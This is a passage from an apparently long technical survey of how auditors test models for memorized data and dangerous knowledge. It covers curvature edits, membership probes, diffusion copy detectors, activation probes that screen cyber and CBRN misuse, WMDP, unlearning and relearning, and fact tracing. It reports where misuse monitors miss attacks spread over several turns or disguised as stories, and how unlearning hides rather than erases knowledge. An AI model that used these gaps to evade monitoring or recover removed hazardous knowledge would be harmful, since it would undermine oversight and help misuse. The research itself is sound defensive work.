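| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% relative to the original on company chief executives, but hardly changed on countries' largest cities.

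Low average curvature is a poor test for memorized text. It shows that few inputs depend strongly on a component, but the model might use that component to recite a passage, recall a rare fact or do a precise calculation. Merullo and colleagues could not tell whether the model had memorized arithmetic problems or solved them with a mechanism that other tasks rarely use.

Bernstein and colleagues give a simple model of why such a deletion can help and hurt. Each of n training examples has r useful features and a "barcode" of d random numbers. The barcode says nothing about the correct label, but with limited data a linear regression uses it to fit errors in the labels. Deleting the barcode's weights after training lowers the expected squared error on new data by

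$$\Delta R = s^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1},$$

where $s^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With n = 1,000, r = 10 and d = 400, the reduction is about 0.68 times the noise variance. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which directions make up the barcode. If a useful feature is weak, its direction blends with the barcode's, and deleting flat directions removes both. This could explain the loss of rare facts in OLMo, though neither study tested that explanation.

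### Which layer and which data

Bernstein and colleagues also checked the account on a small image classifier, for which they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the training data. When they kept only the 45 steepest directions of the first layer's weights, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed near its maximum, but the classifier got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise images.

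In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. The steepest directions across the whole network favoured the correct labels when they computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only. When they included the mislabelled images, this separation disappeared, although some individual layers still showed it. An auditor looking for bad examples may not have a clean dataset from which to compute the curvature.

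The average also did not describe individual images well. Noise images contributed mostly to the flat directions in the first layer, as expected, but mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout, so an auditor could not find them by looking for images that depend on flat directions.

Bernstein and colleagues then computed the curvature for one image at a time and deleted that image's steepest directions. After the deletion, the classifier was more likely to stop giving its original answer for a memorized image than for an ordinary one. But deleting nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy on the noise images as a group from 100% to 75.6%. The noise images evidently shared some directions, so the assumption that each memorized example has its own direction is only approximately true.

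### Membership probes

Activations may also contain traces of training on a particular example. Feldman and Zhang found indirect evidence of this when they tried to estimate their score with less compute. They took a network trained on all the data, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on random subsets. This method failed completely to detect memorized examples. They conclude that most memorization takes place in the deeper representation, which had already been trained on the examples left out of each subset.

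Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, looked for such traces by training a linear probe at every layer of a language model to separate texts that had been in the training data from texts that had not. On a benchmark of Wikipedia text, the best probe for Qwen2-7B reached an AUROC of 0.78, around layer 20.

The texts outside the training data in that benchmark are newer, so a probe could succeed by detecting recent subjects. Dai and colleagues compared the probe with a classifier that used only word frequencies and other surface statistics, and the probe did substantially better. This makes it less likely that the probe merely detects recent subjects, but activations may reveal a text's date in ways that word frequencies do not.

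Two tests on the fine-tuning data of another model, Tulu 3, did not use a date cut-off. Probes at the second-to-last layer reached AUROCs of only 0.553 and 0.605, too low for an auditor to rely on when deciding whether a single disputed document was in the training data.

### Representation or readout

Training on a text could add information to the activations, or it could change how well the model converts information already there into predictions. Dai and colleagues separated the two by measuring how well one can predict the next token of the target text from layer ℓ. They compared three losses: $L_{\text{null}}$ from token frequencies alone, $L_{\text{probe}}$ from a linear probe, and $L_{\text{out}}$ from applying the model's own output layer directly to the activations. The scores for decodable and used information are

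$$D(\ell) = \langle L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}\rangle, \qquad U(\ell) = \langle L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{out}}\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets are averages over tokens. To isolate the effect of membership, they computed how much training changed each score on the texts it included, then subtracted the change on comparable texts it did not include. If U rises by 0.3 for the included texts and 0.1 for the others, the effect is 0.2.

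Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems increased both D and U more for problems in the training set than for others. Some membership tests first train the suspect model further, using reinforcement learning to reward it for reconstructing the candidate text. This further training generally made the model's readout worse, but less so for texts it had already trained on. In the stronger version of these tests, U differed between previously trained-on and new problems by 0.18 on one set and 0.20 on another, with no comparable difference in D. The signal therefore came mainly from the readout.

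Neither score helps much if training never used the target text. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on 640 mathematics problems, including 64 from a benchmark, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They then tried to identify those 64 from the model's loss on the written reference solutions.

| Training that included the 64 problems | AUROC of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
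| Fine-tuning on the solutions, one pass | 0.661 |
| Fine-tuning on the solutions, two passes | 0.908 |
| Reinforcement learning, later checkpoint | 0.494 |

Reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 14.1% to 17.0% on the included problems and lowered it from 13.2% to 8.8% on 64 others. But the reward never depended on the reference solutions, so the loss on those solutions changed by nearly the same amount for both groups. The membership effects on D and U in the deep layers were also tiny, at 0.002 and 0.028. An auditor looking for this kind of contamination might do better to measure the loss on the final answers or on solutions the model writes, though Dai and colleagues did not test this.

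### Suppressing recitation through activations

Zhang, Shang and Li tried to stop recitation without changing the weights. They began by comparing the model with a reference model that had seen the relevant text less often. For the token $x_t$ at position t, the difference is

$$\omega_t = \log p(x_t\mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

In the phrase "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models may confidently predict "is", so ω is near zero at that word. If only the main model has learned the digits, ω is large at the digits.

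At the positions where ω is positive, the method combines each activation h with the gradient g of the log-probability with respect to that activation:

$$M = \sum_t h_t g_t^{\top}.$$

It then finds a direction u to read and a direction v to change, so that $u^{\top}Mv$ is large while the response along u at other positions stays small. During generation, the model's activation becomes

$$h' = h - \beta\,(u\cdot h)\,v \quad\text{if } |u\cdot h| > \varepsilon,$$

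and otherwise stays the same. Without the threshold ε, this would be equivalent to inserting a linear layer with the weights $I - \beta v u^{\top}$. The threshold lets the method leave most tokens alone, which an ordinary change to the weights could not do.

The intervention cut recitation in Pythia-6.9B from 89.3% to 7.0% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.2. Merullo and colleagues reported a smaller rise, though the two studies used different models and test passages. In another test, on a model trained with three copies of each personal record, the intervention cut recitation from 77% to 1% but lowered a measure of the model's usefulness from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the model still recited 84% of the records after the intervention. An auditor cannot treat suppression as deletion, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the intervention.

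### Detecting copied images

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and they sometimes reproduce training images. Researchers have compared activation-based and geometry-based detectors of this memorization on the same images. The geometry-based detectors measure how the model's output or its probability estimate changes as the image changes and the weights stay fixed, which is different from the loss geometry described so far.

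In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason to look at activations. They proved that, under certain conditions on the data, a small network with more hidden units than training images has a solution that stores each training image in the weights of a separate unit. A memorized image then activates one unit strongly, while an image from a well-represented group spreads its activation over several. The standard deviation of the activations distinguishes the two cases. For example, the vectors (10, 0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5, 5) have the same length, but their standard deviations are 4.3 and 0.

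They used this as a detector and compared it with a landscape method that Ross and colleagues published in 2025. Neither method needs the text prompt that produced the image.

| Diffusion model | AUROC, landscape | AUROC, activations | Caught at 1% false alarms, landscape | Caught at 1% false alarms, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 0.956 | 0.987 | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Model trained on ImageNet | 0.971 | 0.995 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
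| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 1.3% | 98.4% |

Activations did better on all three models and were two to eight times as fast. The catch rates are less certain than the AUROCs because the CIFAR-10 test had only 100 images that were not memorized, so a 1% false-alarm rate there means one image.

The landscape methods have since improved. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences*, start from the fact that if a pixel varies little among the images a model could generate, the log-probability curves sharply along that pixel. For a normal distribution, the curvature is one divided by the variance, so a variance of 4 gives a curvature of 0.25 and a variance of 0.01 gives 100. But a pixel can also vary little because the prompt asks for a black background. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature that the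 model has without the prompt:

$$\Delta_i = \big[-\partial_i^2 \log p(x\mid c)\big] - \big[-\partial_i^2 \log p(x)\big],$$

where x is the noisy image at the last generation step, i is a pixel and c is the prompt. They also use a simpler approximation, the squared difference between the first derivatives of the two log-probabilities.

| Detector | AUROC and share caught, Stable Diffusion v1.4 | AUROC and share caught, Stable Diffusion v2.1 |
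|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 0.861, 8.2% | 0.775, 0% |
| Curvature with the baseline subtracted | 0.997, 98.2% | 0.995, 95.0% |
| Difference in first derivatives | 0.997, 98.2% | 0.997, 96.8% |

The shares are again at a 1% false-alarm rate. Subtracting the baseline turned a poor detector into a very good one. These figures are slightly higher than those for activations, but Kim and Lee used a different set of non-memorized images and averaged over four generated images per prompt. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method based on the same difference in first derivatives almost matched activations on Stable Diffusion, at 0.986 and 96.1%, but activations were faster and needed no prompt.

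Kim and Lee's method can also show which part of an image the model copied. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the regions it identified had an average overlap of 0.953 with the known copied regions, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.564 for an attention-based method. The attention-based method did better on v2.1 (0.956 against 0.866), where most of the memorized prompts were for pictures of flooring with simple backgrounds.

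### Curvature and the number of copies

In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature of the training loss with respect to the image. They trained diffusion models on small sets of photographs, including six sets of 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images, and generated 10,000 images to count copies of the training images.

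The average curvature on a model's training images rose as the model began to copy more. On photographs of faces, the average curvature on new images separated from the training average at about the point where copying accelerated. The loss on new ImageNet images kept falling even as the models copied more, so a developer watching only that loss would have missed the copying. Curvature does not always give an early warning, because the largest relative gap between the two averages came when the ImageNet models were already copying heavily.

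Once copying was widespread, the face model reproduced every training image, some far more often than others, but an image's curvature had little relation to how often the model copied it.

Sule and colleagues then returned to Feldman's comparison and defined an image's memorization as the average difference in its log-probability between models trained with and without it. They proved an upper bound on the related change in loss. If training has made the losses and gradients small, the main term that depends on the image is

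$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\kappa_i\,d_i^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the distance to the nearest other training image and $\kappa_i$ is the squared size of the curvature at image i in a model trained without it. An auditor usually doesn't have that second model. A large bound also doesn't establish that the image was memorized. In a partial test, the researchers removed ten heavily copied images together and retrained. The curvature roughly followed the change in loss until the models became extremely overfitted.

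### Testing one item or a whole model

Average curvature can help a developer decide when to stop training or which weight components to remove, but because it describes the model as a whole, it does not show an auditor which documents the model has memorized. Retraining, recitation tests, membership probes and the image detectors all give results for individual items, although current membership probes are too weak to establish whether a particular item was in the training data.

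The more reliable tests for memorization of individual items usually compare the model with one less likely to have memorized them. Zhang, Shang and Li checked this for language models by predicting which tokens become much more probable when a model trains on the text containing them. The difference between a model and its reference, both with 2.8 billion parameters, predicted these tokens for a separate 6.9-billion-parameter model with an AUROC of 0.95. The target model's confidence alone scored 0.48, about the same as guessing.

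For a disputed document, an auditor should first prompt the model with the beginning and check whether it recites the rest. If it does not, the auditor can compare the model's loss on the document with that of an earlier checkpoint or a similar model that had less exposure to it. A detector based on activations could help where no such model exists, but auditors would first need to test it on documents known to be inside and outside the training data, from the same sources and dates as the disputed one.

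## Auditing for dangerous knowledge

A developer may want to keep a language model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An auditor can ask whether a given request is for such help, whether the model has the knowledge to provide it, and which training documents that knowledge came from. These questions need separate evidence, because a model can recognize a request for attack code without being able to write any, and it can have knowledge that no user has asked for.

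### Screening requests with probes

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the refusals, so companies also monitor conversations. Having an equally capable second model read every conversation could double the cost of the service, whereas a probe uses activations the first model has already computed.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since put probes informed by this work into use. Long prompts were a particular difficulty. Some had more than 900,000 tokens, nearly all of them harmless code, so averaging over all tokens would almost erase the signal from a short harmful request. The probe they selected instead averages over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. In simplified form, its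 score is

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},$$

where $v_j$ is the score of token j and $\alpha_j$ is a weight that the probe learns to assign. The table compares it with a probe that averages over the whole prompt and with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt as a classifier.

| Error | Whole-prompt average | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
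| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, disguised as narratives | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

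Taking the highest score is also risky because a long prompt has many chances to trigger a false alarm. One variant that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

Kramár and colleagues combined all the errors into one weighted figure, which was 2.64% for the selected probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The weighting counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the large gap between the two methods on disguised attacks has little effect on the figure. But the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide.

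Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. A linear probe screens all traffic, and whatever it flags goes to a second probe combined with a language-model classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use and adds about 1% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes and separate classifiers pick up different signals, so combining them can work better than either alone.

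AI agents pose a further problem, because one long conversation can mix harmful steps with harmless ones. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide agents' conversations into chunks and label each one. They then trained a small recurrent network on the activations of Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. They set the thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the network caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. With a 1% limit, the figures were 65.0% and 27.7%.

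The probe outperformed Kimi K3 mainly at locating the harm. At the 5% setting, the probe caught 94.1% of the conversations that contained any harm, and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The probe also flagged more of the harmless chunks, 10.8% against 7.2%. It had trained on labels from the same procedure that labelled the test data, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On isolated security requests, language-model monitors did better at low false-alarm rates.

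None of these studies compares probes with a detector based on loss gradients. Such a detector would need a target to compute the loss, and the obvious target, the model's reply, does not exist when the request arrives. It would also need a backward pass for every request. Activations are therefore the practical choice for screening, though nobody has shown that they are more accurate.

### The WMDP test and unlearning

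A model can refuse to reveal dangerous knowledge, so auditors often test for it with multiple-choice questions. The usual set is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover related knowledge that is not itself hazardous, so a high score is only indirect evidence of a dangerous ability.

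The auditor normally checks which of the four answer letters the model considers most probable. Random guessing would score 25%, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the biology questions. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options. For this version, they compute the loss on each answer separately and treat the answer with the lowest average loss per token as the model's choice.

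Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. Some methods simply raise the loss on the texts to be forgotten. RMU, the method that Li, Pan and colleagues proposed along with the test, changes the activations instead. It minimizes

$$\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\rVert^2.$$

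The first term pushes the activations on dangerous text towards a random direction u of length c. The second keeps the activations on other text close to $h_0$, their values in the original model. If this works, the WMDP score falls towards 25% while the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changes. Both scores measure only the model's answers at its current weights.

### Looking for leftover knowledge with probes

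*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examines the activations of unlearned models on WMDP and two other benchmarks. At each layer, the researchers trained a new decoder to produce some of the forgotten answers, then tested it on others. They conclude that current unlearning methods mostly leave the knowledge in the activations and make the model's own decoder insensitive to it.

For example, suppose one entry of the activation separates right answers from wrong ones, and unlearning sets to zero all the later weights that use this entry. The model will then answer at chance, but a new decoder that gives the entry a nonzero weight can answer correctly. This matters if someone has downloaded the weights and can attach a new decoder, which a person who can only chat with the model cannot do.

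A probe can also succeed when the model has retained nothing. It may pick up a shortcut in the questions, such as the length of the correct answer, or learn the task from its own training examples. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) concludes that raw probe accuracy is not a safe test of erasure, and notes that any probe can tell one memorized passage from a paraphrase because the words differ. In a small transformer trained to recall one sentence, a probe still scored a perfect 1.000 after each of five unlearning methods. It scored 0.922 even after the researchers removed the behaviour by training on the outputs of a model that had never memorized the sentence.

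A better test compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the material. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) includes this control for image classifiers. After one unlearning method, a linear probe still identified 46.0% of the images in the removed class, but the figure was close to that for a classifier retrained without the class. A network can presumably recognize a new kind of animal using features it learned from other animals. The evidence for leftover knowledge is therefore the difference

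$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{unlearned}) - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{probe}}(\text{never trained}),$$

not the first term alone.

Another approach tests whether the rest of the model can still use the knowledge. *Representational Inertia* (2026) replaces an unlearned model's activations at one layer with those of the original model on the same question, then lets the unlearned model continue. For a model treated with RMU, doing this at layer 6 restored accuracy on WMDP biology questions to its original level, even though two of the altered blocks came later. However, the paper acknowledges that the original model's activations may have supplied the answer. A direction computed from the unlearned model alone recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is better evidence that some knowledge had remained.

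### How quickly knowledge returns

An auditor can also retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and measure how fast the loss falls on the others. The loss on the retrained facts would be uninformative, because retraining would teach those facts even to a model that had never known them. This is a loss-geometry test because it tracks the loss on the other facts as the weights move along one path.

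Two models can have the same high loss and respond very differently. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the correct answer to fact i has probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b k_i}}.$$

Each fact i has its own weight $k_i$, and all facts share b. The original model has b = 1 and $k_i$ = 4 for every fact, so $p_i$ is 0.98. Unlearning sets b to 0 and leaves every $k_i$ unchanged. A model that never learned the facts has b = 1 and $k_i$ = 0. Each model then takes one training step of size 0.25 on fact 1.

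| | Unlearned model | Model that never learned |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each fact before the step | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Gradient dot product of facts 1 and 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Loss on fact 2 after the step | 0.13 | 0.69 |

In the unlearned model, the step raises b to 0.5, which brings back every fact at once. In the other model, the step changes only $k_1$. The losses before the step do not distinguish the two models, but the gradients do.

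Studies of real models have found similar behaviour. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes neurons that learn during unlearning to suppress the display of knowledge instead of removing it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), retraining restored what a 6-billion-parameter model had apparently forgotten, although prompting, jailbreaks, examples in the prompt and reduced numerical precision all failed to do so. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints from two methods that had nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten material but recovered different amounts of it after the same retraining. A drop in recall, such as the one on rare facts after Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, is therefore not enough for an auditor to conclude that the facts are gone.

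The speed of relearning also depends on how the auditor retrains the model. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) turns the delay in relearning into a score, whose sensitivity depends on the step size. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge returned mainly when the retraining text was structured like the forgotten text, whether or not their topics overlapped. Training a small set of added weights restored the knowledge faster than training all the weights.

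A model that never trained on the material is a useful control here too. *UNO* (2025) compares unlearned image generators with such a control after brief retraining. Unlearned models of faces regained the removed attribute 1.3 to 1.5 times as strongly as the control, while unlearned models of handwritten digits regained less than the control. Slower relearning than the control does not prove complete erasure, because unlearning may have damaged the model's ability to learn.

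*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) comes closest to testing whether an internal measurement predicts relearning. Its measure, J-Access, estimates how accessible the forgotten knowledge still is before any retraining. Among models unlearned by the same method, J-Access correlated with later recovery at 0.45 in one version and 0.71 in another, but it did not predict which facts would return. The researchers suggest that retraining on a few facts reopens a pathway common to all of them, much as raising b does in the example. An auditor could use such a measure to compare the risk from several models, but not to establish that a particular fact is gone.

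None of the studies described here directly compares the two representations. Doing so would require computing both probe accuracy and the gradient products between facts for a set of unlearned models, then checking which better predicts recovery.

### Finding the documents behind a fact

The documents that state a fact may not be the ones that most affect a model's prediction of it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* with 5,415 harmless facts, such as which country a college is in. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model and searched all 365 million passages of its training data for each fact.

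Their gradient method, TrackStar, is related to influence functions. It divides each entry of a passage's gradient by that entry's typical size during training, compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, applies a curvature correction and scales the length to one. The correction also gives less weight to gradient directions common to all test questions, so passages do not rank highly just for resembling the question template. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query, and with Gecko, a separate text-embedding model.

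The table shows the share of facts for which the top ten passages included one that stated the fact. To measure influence, the researchers took one further training step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten passages.

| Method | Stating passage in top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
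| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04 points |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar found passages with more than twice the effect on the prediction. The plain dot product did badly on both measures because it tended to retrieve long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state each fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices.

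Some influential passages support a guess instead of stating the fact. When the model correctly predicted that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different man with the same first name. The model may have associated the name with Ethiopia. Both TrackStar's scores and the influence measure start from the final weights, so neither directly shows what a passage did earlier in training.

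Word search is the better starting point for an audit that aims to find documents containing dangerous information. Gradient search could then find documents that contribute to the model's knowledge of that information without stating it. TrackStar's gradient search returned more passages that state the fact as the model grew and trained for longer, so the two searches may overlap more in stronger models.

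Chang and colleagues did not test the model's own activations. Schoenegger and Roth's fact-tracing comparison covered both loss geometry and activations but measured only how much they agreed, so it remains unknown which is better for auditing a model for dangerous knowledge.

### Removing the documents before training

O'Brien and colleagues tested what happens when a model never trains on the relevant documents. They compiled a list of terms from biology papers related to the WMDP questions and removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, they used a text classifier to choose which flagged documents from the last phase of training to put back. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

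The filtered models scored at chance on the version of WMDP without answer options and showed no clear decline in general abilities. They also resisted retraining on 305 million tokens of related biology text over 10,000 steps, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

A second test retrained the models on general Wikipedia text. This had no effect on the biology scores of the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that redirects the activations on dangerous text. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the model the answers, so this is strong evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

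Models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information, answering well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked when the model was both retrained and given such a passage. A developer who filters the data would therefore still need to screen requests, especially if the model can search the web.

The experiment shows that the removed documents together supplied much of the knowledge, but not which of them mattered. The filter probably removed many harmless documents too. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that filtering individual tokens works better than removing whole documents. Researchers could test whether activations or gradients would make the filter more precise by using each to choose the same number of documents to remove, training a model without each set, and comparing the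 models' WMDP scores.

O'Brien and colleagues have also released their models, which could serve as the control that many unlearning audits lack. An auditor could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model until it scores the same on WMDP as a filtered model, then test whether probes or gradients better distinguish the two.
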